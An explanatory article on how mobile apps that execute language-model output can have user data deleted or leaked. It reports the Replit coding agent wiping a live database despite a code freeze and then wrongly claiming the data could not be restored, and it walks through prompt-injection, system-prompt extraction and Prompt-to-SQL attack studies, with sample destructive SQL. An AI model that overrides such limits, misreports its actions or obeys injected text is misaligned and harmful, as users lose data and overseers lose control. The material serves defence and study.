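# Harmful model-generated instructions in mobile AI apps and the data they destroy or expose

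## How a mobile app turns a model's text into actions

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Many phone apps now contain such a model or call one over the internet, and use it to answer questions, summarise messages or draft replies. Some of these apps also treat the model's output as an instruction and carry it out by querying a database, running a script, calling one of their own functions or tapping a button for the user. If the output is wrong, because the model made a mistake or because someone manipulated the model, the app may delete, alter or leak its user's data.

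Text from a model can harm data only when other software runs it. If a model writes a valid command to erase a database and the app only displays it in a chat bubble, the records stay intact. The *host app* is the mobile app that contains or calls the model and acts on its output. A *generated instruction* is any model output that software will carry out, and the *executor* is the component that carries it out, such as SQLite, the small database engine that ships with both Android and iOS.

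Suppose a task-list app with a built-in assistant holds 240 tasks, 36 of them finished, and the user asks the assistant to clear the finished ones. One task came from another person through a shared list, and its notes contain an instruction for the assistant to delete everything. The user should end up with 204 tasks, but will have none if the assistant follows the instruction in the notes. This app is invented, but Google warns about much the same failure in its Android Developers guidance. *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* gives the example of an attacker who tricks a task-management assistant into deleting all of the user's tasks.

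### The path from request to effect

The path begins with the *prompt*, the full text that the model receives. The user typed one short sentence. Before it, the host app puts the developer's standing instructions and a description of the functions that the model may use. After it, the app adds the tasks, including the shared one, so that the assistant can answer questions about them. The prompt now holds words from the developer, the user and a third person in one stream of text. Other apps supply other material; *FlexServe* (2026), a paper on running models securely on phones, mentions chat history and the contents of the screen.

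The model then writes its output, which in many apps is a *function call*. This is structured text that names one of the app's functions and supplies its arguments, the values the function will use. For the user's request, the right call would be something like `delete_tasks(status="finished")`. Models cannot reliably tell instructions from data that reads like instructions, so the shared task may cause the model to write `delete_tasks(status="any")` instead.

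The host app then parses the output, turning the text into a function name and values that a program can use. Parsing catches errors such as a misspelled function or a missing bracket, but it finds none here because both calls are well formed and each passes a value that the function accepts. The parser does not check whether the user asked for the deletion.

The executor then runs the function, which sends SQLite a deletion command with a condition. SQLite deletes every row that meets the condition, which is 36 rows for one call and 240 for the other. The database engine works correctly in both cases, but the larger deletion includes 204 unfinished tasks because one word in one argument is different.

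Data can also leave the phone. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes guidance on software security, describes such a leak in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*. A user asks a tool to summarise a web page that contains instructions for the model. The model gathers sensitive content from the user's conversation and sends it to a server controlled by an attacker, and the app does not inspect the output first.

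Sometimes the part of an app that displays a reply also acts on it. If a reply contains an image's address, an app that formats replies like a web page may fetch the image automatically, and the address can carry private data to whoever runs the server. OWASP's current list of risks now covers such display components, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti. An app that only displays a model's text is therefore safe in this respect if it shows plain text, but may not be if it shows more than that.

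Many assistants repeat this process several times for one request. The result of each function call goes back into the prompt, the model writes another call, and each round can bring in new outside content. This makes the behaviour hard to test. *Mobile App Analysis in the New Era* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for examining apps, notes that the same input to a model may produce different outputs. Even if an assistant clears finished tasks correctly in fifty tests, the developer can't be sure what it will do with the next list.

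### Where the model runs, and how many apps have one

A model can run on the phone itself or in the cloud, on computers that belong to the model's vendor or the app's developer. Most apps used the cloud in an early study from 2025, *LLMs in Mobile Apps* by Hau, Hassan and Zhou, which found 149 open-source Android apps with a language model component on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 132 called a model through a vendor's API, the interface that lets one program use another over the internet. The rest opened a chatbot's website inside the app, called a model on a back-end server, ran one on the phone, or combined two of these approaches. OpenAI's models appeared in 111 apps and Google's in 41. Most of the apps were chatbots.

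The 149 apps are a modest sample. One person wrote all the code in 101 of them, and the median app had eight stars, which GitHub users give to bookmark a project. The sample is useful for seeing how hobbyists and small teams connected a model to an app, but not for estimating what share of all apps has one. Wu and colleagues still drew on this dataset in their September 2026 survey of the field to describe how apps build models in.

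Running a model on the phone has become easier. *FlexServe* lists small models that vendors have released for this purpose, including Llama, Phi-4, Qwen3 and Gemma. *Less Is More* (2026), a case study of adding a small model to an Android word-guessing game, names software that runs such models, including Google's LiteRT-LM and Android's AICore. It reports that models with hundreds of millions to billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) now fit on a smartphone. Running the model on the phone improves privacy because the prompt need not leave the device, and the feature works without a connection. But if the model writes the wrong call, it can empty the task list's database as completely as a model in a data centre would, even when the phone is offline.

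The newest count of apps with these features comes from Obelisk Club, a small app developer. Its *App Store 2026 in numbers* (2026) covers 178,637 apps that appeared in the App Store's top charts in 173 countries and regions between October 9 and November 6, 2026. Of these, 17,456 (9.8%) used a term such as AI, GPT, machine learning or chatbot in their name or at the start of their description. In the Graphics & Design category, the share was 43%.

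Counts that use other definitions differ widely from that figure. Sensor Tower (2026), a market research firm, reported in June that more than 200,000 apps mention AI in their descriptions, but did not give the total number of apps. TechRadar's *Shock report claims Android apps have leaked over 730TB of user data* describes an investigation by the outlet Cybernews, which found 38,630 apps claiming AI features among 1.8 million on Google Play, or about 2%. NowSecure (2026), which sells app security testing, found AI components in 53% of 50,000 apps it had tested.

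Part of the spread comes from what counts as AI. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAID*, used a language model to identify AI components in Android apps published between 2019 and 2023, and 54.8% of the components did computer vision, such as recognising objects in a picture. A face filter, for example, uses AI but writes no text that could be executed. Most of those apps predate the rush to add chatbots, so the balance has probably shifted since, but a later scan points the same way. BetaNews' *Mobile apps expose sensitive data and create privacy risks* reports that of 183,000 apps scanned in 2025, 33,396 used AI and only 3,541 sent data to an AI service over the network. Those 3,541 are about 2% of the apps scanned, though the count leaves out models that run on the phone.

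None of these surveys counted the apps that execute a model's output, so they don't measure how many users are exposed. About one in ten apps on the charts advertises AI. The share that lets a language model delete or send anything must be smaller, by an unknown amount.

### Whose rights the executor uses

Phones already have strong defences against hostile apps. The operating system separates each app's files and processes from those of other apps, which is called the *app sandbox*. On Android, every app runs under its own user identity, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, prevents one app from opening another's private files. Inside its sandbox, each app has private storage for its databases, settings and saved documents. To use things outside the sandbox, such as the address book or the camera, the app needs a *permission*, which the operating system grants, often after asking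 the user.

None of this protects the 204 tasks. The sandbox keeps other apps away from an app's data, but the executor normally runs as part of the host app and has the same rights. When the deletion command reaches SQLite, the operating system treats it as the task-list app changing its own database, which is ordinary behaviour and needs no permission.

The shared task lets the person who wrote it act on the user's database, which the sandbox would otherwise prevent. Even if they had their own app on the user's phone, it could not open the database without breaking the operating system's defences. Such a break is possible in principle, since *FlexServe* puts Android's kernel at 40 million lines of code with 9,756 recorded vulnerabilities. But the shared task doesn't exploit a kernel flaw. It only has to reach a program that already has the right to open the database. Security researchers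 call such a program a *confused deputy*, because someone who lacks its rights tricks it into using them.

An app's permissions extend what a model's output can affect. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* lists what an attacker might reach through a model with too much freedom. The list includes files, databases and SharedPreferences (Android's simple store for settings) inside the app, and text messages, phone calls, social media posts, system settings and purchases outside it. A user who lets the task-list app read contacts, perhaps to invite a colleague to a list, grants that permission to the whole app. If the developer later gives the assistant a function that looks up contacts, Android does not have to show the user another permission request.

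Still, the sandbox limits the damage. An assistant confined to the task-list app cannot access a banking app's private storage, whatever instructions a shared task contains. This limit fails in two cases. In the first, the executor runs on a server with the server's permissions. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a tool meant to read one user's documents that connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's. In the second, an agent operates the phone through its screen. Wu and colleagues describe agents that read the interface and carry out many steps across several apps, so their access is closer to that of a person holding the unlocked phone.

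### Three weaknesses in one failure

What goes wrong in the task-list app falls under three of the ten main security risks that OWASP lists for software built on language models. Prompt injection ranks first, excessive agency third and improper output handling tenth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. OWASP (2026) dates the current edition of the list to August 3.

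*Prompt injection* is text that makes a model follow someone's instructions against the intent of the developer or the user. It is direct if the user types it and indirect if it is in content that the model reads, such as a website, a file or a shared task. On a phone, indirect injection is the greater concern. Direct injection only lets users do what they could already do by hand, such as wiping their own list, unless the assistant can also reach a server that holds other people's data.

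*Improper output handling* means passing model output to other software without adequate checks. OWASP reasons that anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so an app that trusts the output gives those people indirect access to its functions. In one of its examples, a user asks a chat feature that writes database queries for one that deletes every table, and the app runs the query without checking it, deleting the tables. In an article that applies the 2025 edition of OWASP's list to mobile apps, NowSecure writes that the problem is likely to occur in database queries written by a model and in scripts that run in a WebView, the browser component that apps embed to show web pages.

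*Excessive agency* means giving a model more functions, rights or independence than its task needs. OWASP distinguishes it from improper output handling, which concerns how closely the app checks the model's output. An app might check that every call is correctly formed and still give the model access to a function the model should not have.

The lost tasks involved all three problems. The text in the shared task was the prompt injection. Running the call without comparing it with the request was improper output handling. The excessive agency existed before anyone shared a task, because the feature for clearing finished tasks came with a function that could delete any task, and the app ran that function without asking the user.

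The developer could have limited the possible loss by offering a narrower function that takes no arguments and clears only finished tasks. The injected text could still mislead the model, but the worst available call would delete the 36 finished tasks, which the user wanted gone anyway. If the user had only asked a question about the list, however, the same text could have led the model to delete those 36 tasks when the user meant to keep them as a record.

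OWASP describes a similar case in which data leaks. A personal assistant can access a mailbox to summarise incoming mail, but the extension the developer chose can also send messages. An attacker sends an email that tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. OWASP gives three remedies: an extension that can only read mail, a read-only login to the mail service, or a rule that the user must review each message and press "send".

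The rankings are weak evidence of which vulnerability harms phone users most. Invicti explains that three-quarters of the weight comes from a vote among practitioners and a quarter from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. The list's explanation is a "defense effect", in which developers already work hard against prompt injection, so fewer clean attacks reach the databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if victims never learned what had happened to them. Someone who finds their task list empty is more likely to blame a bug than to file a vulnerability report.

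The loss does not require an attacker either. OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damaging actions whatever the cause of the model's error, including a vague request or a poorly performing model. The 2026 edition also moved misinformation, its heading for false model output, from ninth place to seventh, because it ranked far higher in the incident record than in the vote. OWASP writes that when model output drives a function call, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". For example, a user with no shared tasks might ask the assistant to clear out the old stuff. If the model takes that to mean all 240 tasks, the same function empties the same table.

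## How a model comes to write a harmful instruction

The call that empties the task list can come from a note planted in a shared task, a vague request that the model misreads, a user who deliberately misuses the assistant, or someone who has altered the app. All four are possible because of how a model chooses its next words.

### One sequence of tokens

A model receives its prompt as a single row of numbers. Software splits the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the notes in the shared task into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model uses the whole row to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the end of the row, and the process repeats until the output is complete.

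Suppose the model has written `delete_tasks(status=` and must now supply the value. Without the hostile note in the prompt, it might give "finished" a probability of 99.9%. The note might lower that to 95%, with most of the remainder going to "any". These numbers are invented, but the note does change the odds, as every other part of the prompt does. If the software then picks "any", the app parses and runs the call as usual.

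Vendors mark the parts of a prompt with special tokens that show where the developer's instructions end and where the user's message or the result of a function call begins. The vendor's software normally stops outsiders from inserting real markers. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text. Although the model learns during training to give more weight to text after some markers than after others, nothing in the calculation prevents the words of a shared task from affecting the output.

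An assistant that completely blocked the text of a task couldn't answer questions about the task. Sometimes the assistant should also act on that text. If the user writes "do the first thing on my list" and the first task is to email Anna the agenda, the assistant should send the email. Whether it should obey a sentence depends on who wrote the sentence and what the user wanted, and it may not be able to tell either from the sentence alone.

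A developer can give SQLite a command with a blank in it and supply the value separately. SQLite works out what the command does before it fills in the blank, so no wording in the value can turn a search into a deletion. Language models have no equivalent of the blank, so wording in the data they read can change what they do.

Vendors can train the model to prefer instructions from the right source. They give it many prompts that contain rogue instructions and adjust its parameters until it is more likely to ignore those instructions. OpenAI automates the search for such prompts with GPT-Red, a model trained to attack other models, which sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. It uses GPT-Red in training its production models, and reports six times fewer failures on its hardest test of direct injection. Such training can make bad calls rare but can't rule them out, because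 nobody can train a model on every text that a stranger might write. A rule that must always hold has to be in ordinary code outside the model, where some defences also track the source of each piece of text.

### Users who attack the app directly

The simplest attack is to type something into the assistant that overrides the developer's instructions. Ibrahim, Tuncay and colleagues (2025) tried this on Android apps in their study *LM-Scout*. Many developers had restricted the model through its prompt, for example by telling a travel assistant to answer only questions about travel. In 42 apps the model declined to write code, and the researchers got around this in 26 of them, mostly because the developer's wording had gaps. They also got models in 34 of 58 apps to reveal instructions that the developer kept on a server, where users could not look them up.

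Two of the apps kept the file with the model's instructions behind a login. The login kept users out but did not restrict the model, which could already read the file, so the researchers got its contents by questioning the model. This is another, smaller example of the confused deputy problem.

The apps in this study used older models, and newer ones resist direct injection much better. Direct injection mainly threatens other people's data when the assistant works through a shared server. If a shop's support assistant can look up any order, a customer who persuades it to ignore its instructions may be able to read other customers' orders, unless the server checks that the customer is allowed to make each request.

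Users can also enter an attack directly without knowing it, by copying a prompt from a website and pasting it into an assistant. An app that trusts everything in the user's message will trust the pasted text too, even though a stranger wrote it.

### Hostile text in content the app reads

Indirect injection requires nothing from the user beyond an ordinary request, such as asking for a summary. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) mentions EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract data through indirect injection without the user doing anything.

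The open web gives some idea of the prompt injections people plant in practice. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) searched Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of known injections. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, then reviewed the results by hand. Most of the text found by a simple search was harmless, because articles and papers about prompt injection quote examples of it.

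Much of the rest had little to do with stealing or destroying data. Pranksters tried to change the assistant's tone, and businesses tried to make it recommend them over their competitors. Some site owners wanted to keep AI systems away, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found a few attempts to steal data, none of them advanced. It also found some sites with commands meant to delete every file on the machine of anyone using an AI assistant, and judged the simple injection it examined unlikely to succeed.

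The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the page counts, so the rise could be from a very low base. The company expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because AI systems can now carry out harmful actions more reliably and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

The survey covers only part of the problem for phone apps because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and pages behind a login, as well as private messages and shared task lists. Researchers have attacked Gemini through calendar invitations and emails, which nobody can count by searching the public web. An agent that operates the phone's screen can also pick up instructions hidden on it.

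RSAC, which runs a large security conference, tested an attack on the small on-device model in Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Other developers' apps can call this model through the operating system. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* describes the attack. The researchers believe that Apple filters both the model's input and its output. They wrote a passage that looks like gibberish to people but makes the model perform a task of the attacker's choosing, and combined it with a way of disguising text from the filters.

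The attack succeeded 76% of the time over 100 random prompts. RSAC reported it to Apple on October 15, 2025, and Apple hardened the affected systems in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. RSAC has seen no evidence that anyone used the attack against real users. Scanning incoming text for suspicious sentences may not protect an app from such attacks, because a model can follow instructions that look like gibberish to a person.

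RSAC tested whether it could force the model to write text that RSAC had chosen. In its published example, the model insults the user. RSAC inferred that an attacker might be able to reach health data in the fitness app SmartGym or family videos in the video editor VLLO, because both apps use the model and handle such data, but it did not show an app deleting or leaking anything. SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* reported more firmly that the techniques can allow attackers to manipulate private data in other companies' apps.

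For the attack to expose or change a user's data, the attacker would also need to get the text into something the app passes to the model, and the app would need to act on the output with a function that can read, change or send the data. If a fitness app uses the model only to summarize the week's training and shows the summary as plain text, the attack only produces a strange summary. RSAC estimated that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were using vulnerable apps, based on App Store reviews of apps that Apple had named as using the model and the assumption that between 0.5% and 5% of customers write a review. That estimate includes everyone who had an app that called the model, whether or not the app would act on a forced reply.

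### Tampering with the app or its connection to the model

People who install an app can take its code apart on their own phone, and read and change the data it sends over the network. Ibrahim and colleagues assumed an attacker with these abilities and asked whether the attacker could use an app's model without the developer's limits on payment, length, topic and content, or extract information the developer wanted to keep private.

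The researchers first examined 181 apps by hand and got past at least one restriction in 127 of them, or 70%. Many of the restrictions existed only in the part of the app that the attacker controls. Of the 68 apps that limited the length of a user's message, 63 applied the limit only in the on-screen text box, so an attacker could get past it. The other five enforced it on the server. In 24 apps, the app itself added the developer's instructions to each request before sending it. The researchers could read those instructions in 22 of them, and the other two ran their models on the phone.

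The researchers then built LM-Scout to automate this work and ran it on 2,950 Android apps whose descriptions suggested they used a language model. The tool first searches an app's code for the address of a known model vendor and for an *API key*, the password-like string that the vendor uses to identify and bill a customer. If it finds no working key, it installs the app on a phone, where a vision model taps through the screens to the chat feature and types a question about the capitals of three countries. The answer is easy to recognise, so LM-Scout can find the exchange in the recorded network traffic. Another model then writes a program that sends questions directly to the app's model, and LM-Scout runs it to check that it works.

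LM-Scout produced working programs for 120 apps, about 4% of those it scanned. The true share is probably higher, because most failures occurred when the tool couldn't reach the chat feature. When the researchers did that step by hand for 40 apps, the tool succeeded on 18 more. Some of the fault lay with companies that supply code to app developers. All 22 keyboard apps that used one company's software kit were vulnerable, and the researchers traced this to sample code that put the key inside the app.

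The attackers here gain free use of a model at the developer's expense. One developer ignored the researchers' warning for several months, then replied after attackers had caused the company financial losses. The app's users may notice nothing. Their task lists and photos are on their own phones, and a language model key does not give access to them. *LM-Scout* mentions that attackers might carry out destructive operations on an app's servers but does not demonstrate this.

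Tampering with the prompt also adds little danger. Suppose the task-list app includes in every request a rule that the assistant may delete only finished tasks. A user who removes the rule from their own copy can make the assistant delete their unfinished tasks, which they could already do by hand. To change the rule on other people's phones, an attacker would have to get them to install an altered copy of the app, which could simply include ordinary code that steals their data.

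The main risk again comes from a server that acts on the model's output. If the task lists are on a server and only a rule in the prompt limits the assistant to the user's own lists, removing that rule could expose everyone else's. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend keeping keys and the developer's instructions on the server and enforcing limits there. Keeping the instructions on the server stops an attacker from editing them, but the attacker can still try to write prompts that make the model ignore them. The server therefore also has to check which lists each user may change.

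Stolen instructions may also reveal to an attacker which functions the assistant can call and how the developer has described them. The attacker can then tailor a hostile note to those functions and plant it in another person's list.

### Errors with no attacker

A model may write a harmful instruction because it misreads a vague request or lacks information it needs. If a task-list app puts only the 50 newest tasks in the prompt to save money, and all 50 are finished, the model may treat the whole list as finished and clear it. Even when the request is clear, the model may give a wrong value a higher probability than the right one, as sometimes happens when it gets a date or a name wrong in conversation.

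The best-known case happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding service Replit and posting about it on X. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. When Lemkin asked about it, the agent wrote that it had seen empty results from the database and panicked. It also wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with Replit's rollback feature.

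Nobody had planted an instruction to delete anything. The agent's story about panic should not count as an explanation, since the model produced it the same way it produced the command, by continuing the text. Lemkin had repeatedly stated the freeze, but the model received it only as text in the prompt. This made a deletion less likely but could not prevent one, because the agent still had permission to change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the service would separate development databases from live ones.

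The agent worked on a cloud service rather than a phone and had a developer's rights over a company's database, while an assistant in a phone app usually has only a few functions. But the task-list app has the same weakness if the only protection for unfinished tasks is an instruction in the prompt to leave them alone.

Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as losing data or making unauthorised purchases, in realistic browsing and office settings. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. It was still flagged in some of those tasks, and none of these tests involved phone apps.

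### Why a small failure rate still matters

The same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted nearly all deliberate attacks, withstanding 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of direct ones. OpenAI produced the attacks with GPT-Red, which it also used to train the model, so other kinds of attack might succeed more often. Cross reports that GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, also withstood 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a prompt injection test by Gray Swan, an outside company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

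A resistance of 99.79% means 0.21% of attempts succeed, or about one in 476. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker's chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 0.0021, that chance is 19% after 100 attempts and passes 50% at 330.

An attacker can also send the same message to many people. If it reaches 100,000 users and each user's assistant reads it once, a 0.21% failure rate would produce about 210 failures.

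| Model | Successful indirect attacks | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Expected successes across 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 19% | 210 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 95% | 2,870 |

Real attempts are not independent, as figures for an older model show. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that 17.8% of single attacks succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, eight would give a 79% chance of at least one success. The measured rate reached only 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards. Presumably some attacks keep failing however often someone repeats them, while others succeed quickly. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed, so the setting can matter as much as the model.

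A single hostile note can give an attacker several tries, because it stays in the shared list and the model reads it again whenever the user asks about the list. An attacker can also install the same app, test different notes on their own copy and send only one that has worked. That note is likely to succeed more often than the average one in a test.

Two other things make the risk from injections smaller than the table suggests. GPT-Red is a strong attacker, while most of the injections Google found on the web were crude, and most people's task lists contain no hostile text at all. Ordinary errors don't require hostile text and can happen on any request. If an assistant with 100,000 daily users wrote a wrong deletion once in every 10,000 requests, and each user made one request a day, about ten people a day would be at risk of losing data.

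The published rates also describe some of the strongest models available, which run in the cloud. A free app may use an older or cheaper model, or a small one that runs on the phone. RSAC's 76% isn't comparable with the figures in the table, because it comes from a different kind of test and Apple has since strengthened its defences. But a developer who picks a small model for privacy and offline use should not assume that it resists injection as well as GPT-6 Astra does.

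## Apps that run SQL and code written by the model

When a model can only call functions, the developer decides what each call can do, so a call to `delete_tasks` can only delete tasks. Some apps instead run whatever code the model writes, either in SQL, which is used to query and change databases, or in a general-purpose language such as JavaScript or Python. Some agents that control phones also run shell commands written by the model.

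Developers let apps run SQL and code written by the model because they can't predict every request. A user might ask in which week they finished the most tasks, and few developers would write a function for that. A model can write the query in seconds. But SQL also has commands for deleting and changing records, and the model can write those just as easily.

### The task list in SQL

An app that lets the model write SQL adds the database's schema, a list of its tables and columns, to the prompt. The request to clear finished tasks should then become this statement:

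```sql
DELETE FROM tasks WHERE status = 'finished';
```

The words after `WHERE` are the condition. SQLite compares each of the 240 rows with it and deletes the 36 that match. If the note in the shared task misleads the model, or the model makes an ordinary mistake, the statement may lack a condition:

```sql
DELETE FROM tasks;
```

This is also valid SQL, and it deletes all 240 rows. SQLite doesn't ask whether the user is sure.

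Android also has a built-in `delete` method, which takes the table's name and the condition separately. According to Android Developers' *SQLiteDatabase*, if the condition is null (missing), the method deletes every row and returns 0 instead of the number of rows deleted. An assistant that reported this number would tell the user that it had deleted nothing.

SQL also allows damage that `delete_tasks` does not. One UPDATE statement could give every task the same due date, leaving 240 rows with wrong dates. A DROP statement removes the whole table. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025), a paper on controlling how data flows through AI agents, gives an example in which an agent drops a table after reading a malicious product description it was supposed to summarise. A SELECT statement only reads data, but it could fetch the user's account details from another table in the same database, and the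 app would then put them in the prompt.

### Why bound parameters don't stop it

SQL injection is older than language models. Suppose an app copies whatever a user types in an order-number box into an SQL statement. An attacker can type a piece of SQL there, and the database will treat it as part of the command. The standard defence, which Android Developers' *SQL injection* recommends, is a bound parameter, the blank that SQLite fills in separately:

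```sql
DELETE FROM tasks WHERE status = ?;
```

If an attacker supplies a piece of SQL as the status, SQLite looks for tasks with that odd status and finds none.

Parameter binding works as a defence when the developer writes the SQL statement and only the value comes from outside. When the model writes the statement, the developer controls no part of it, and a destructive statement such as `DELETE FROM tasks` contains no value to bind.

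Letting the model write only the condition is still risky, because a condition that every row meets has the same effect as no condition. Google tells Android developers not to build this part of a statement from untrusted input. If the model supplies only the value, the app can again pass it as a bound parameter. The value "any" would match no rows, because no task has that status. The value "unfinished" would still delete 204 tasks, so the app would have to refuse it.

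### Attacks on SQL chatbots

Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues carried out the first study of these attacks in *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, a paper for the 2025 software engineering conference ICSE. They considered five frameworks (ready-made code for connecting models to other software) and chose the two most popular, LangChain and LlamaIndex. They built a job-listings website with a chatbot that answered questions from a database of users and job postings. The chatbot's database connection could read and change every table.

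LangChain sends the model the user's question and the database schema, and the model writes an SQL query. LangChain runs the query and sends the results back to the model, which writes an answer in plain English. The chain version runs a single query per question, while the agent version can run several, so the results of one query can influence the next.

The researchers ran each attack 20 times with GPT-3.5. They describe the LangChain results and report that they could repeat the attacks on LlamaIndex.

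| Attack | Where the hostile text was | Success on the chain | Success on the agent | Defences that stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table | Chat, no rules in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Change records | Chat, no rules in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
| Copy out a table | Chat, no rules in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Change data despite a rule | Chat | 100% | 100% | Query checking |
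| Read another user's data despite a rule | Chat | 100% | 100% | Query rewriting, preloading |
| Give other users a false answer | Job posting | 100% | 60% | Guard model |
| Replace a victim's email address | Job posting | Needs several queries | 100% | Query checking, guard model |

With no rules in the prompt, the chatbot ran whatever the user requested. The researchers then added a rule against any statement that changes the database. A blunt request to ignore the rule failed, but a reworded one bypassed it every time. The researchers also bypassed a rule that limited users to their own records.

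The attacks through job postings worked without the attacker using the victim's chatbot, because the chatbot read the hostile text when another user asked about jobs. One posting made it reply that there were no jobs. Another made the agent replace a victim's email address with the attacker's, then run a second query to answer the original question as if nothing had happened. The attacker could then take over the account by resetting its password. The shared task in the task-list app enters the prompt the same way.

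The researchers tried seven models. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna were reliable enough to run as both chains and agents, and the attacks on prompts with rules worked on all five. With PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the email attack changed the address but was noticeable, because either the answer revealed the change or the model repeated the update endlessly. Guanaco and Tulu made too many mistakes to run as agents, though most of the attacks worked on them as chains. GPT-4 was the hardest to mislead.

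Pedro and colleagues also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, with up to three hours for each. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible combinations of application, model and attack. Ordinary code in the applications ruled out some other combinations. Dataherald blocked statements that write to the database, and Na2SQL ran only one query per question, so the email attack couldn't work on either. A model that the researchers trained to write attacks produced working prompts for 11 of the 23 combinations.

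### What the defences cost and miss

The researchers built four defences for LangChain. One of them, query checking, examines each SQL statement before it runs and can block anything except a SELECT. It took an average of 0.7 milliseconds and stopped every attack that tried to change the database. A SELECT-only rule suits a chatbot that only answers questions, but the task-list assistant has to delete tasks. Its check would have to distinguish legitimate DELETE statements from harmful ones, which takes more design work.

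Query rewriting replaces each sensitive table in a query with a version that contains only the current user's rows. Even if the model writes a query for every email address, the database returns only that user's address. The rewriting took 1.87 milliseconds on average. The developer has to list the sensitive tables and write the conditions that select the user's rows, and any table left off the list is unprotected.

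Preloading puts the user's own data in the prompt at the start, so the model needs to query the database less. It suits small amounts of data, because every extra word in the prompt adds cost and delay.

The last defence is a guard, a second model that checks query results for planted instructions before they reach the main model. Its final version, running on GPT-3.5, caught all 60 malicious texts in one test and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. The reported time is about 0.43 seconds per check, but the reported total of 64.15 seconds for 60 texts works out at more than a second each. On a phone, the guard would require either another paid request to a server or more battery power.

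The guard's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers compared three versions on those 60 texts and kept the best. The changes that took GPT-3.5 from 55% to 100% also took GPT-4 from 98% to 93%, so the result depends on the combination of model and prompt. The guard missed about five texts in a larger set of 1,120, but that set came from the same analysts' work. The harmless results came from GPT-4, and no false alarms in 150 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%. The researchers also warn that an attacker could attack the guard itself.

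They did not test restricted database accounts, because a developer has to set those up in the database, not in LangChain. They still recommend giving the model only the rights it needs.

### What newer tests have found

The models in that study date from 2023, so its success rates don't describe current ones, but newer models still have the same problem. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted malicious SQL in the table cells and column comments of SQLite databases and had DB-GPT, an open-source agent, analyze them. In 25 tests per model, the attack succeeded 48% of the time with GPT-5.2, 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 24% with each of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

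With so few tests, these differences could be due to chance. The researchers also counted any unauthorised effect as a success, even one confined to a single reply, so the figures don't show how often data was lost. They did not test GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation, which resist injection better.

The system around the model also affected the results. The same attack never succeeded against the commercial service Databricks, whose refusals often cited a security or product policy, but it succeeded in 24% of tests against Google's BigQuery. But when a planted document contradicted the database or the real policy, both services gave the attacker's answer in at least 80% of tests. A wrong answer doesn't itself damage the database, but an app might save it as a record.

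Other recent work offers more advice than measurement. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the model usually carries an attacker's influence to a component, such as a database, that treats the model's output as trusted, rather than creating the weakness itself. For SQL, they rely on Pedro and colleagues' results. A November survey, *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), lists instructions hidden in database records as a threat and recommends read-only access and a check on each query.

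Another approach keeps the records away from the model. In a case study in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), the model writes code to answer a question, and the code processes the data without passing it to any model. In the task-list app, the model would receive the user's request and the column names but not the note in the shared task, so the note could not influence the query. A hostile prompt from the user still could. The assistant would also lose the ability to summarise notes, because that requires giving them to a model.

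### Code written by the model on servers

General-purpose code can do more damage than SQL. A Python program can open files, start other programs and connect to the internet. Security researchers call it remote code execution when an outsider can choose the code that someone else's computer runs.

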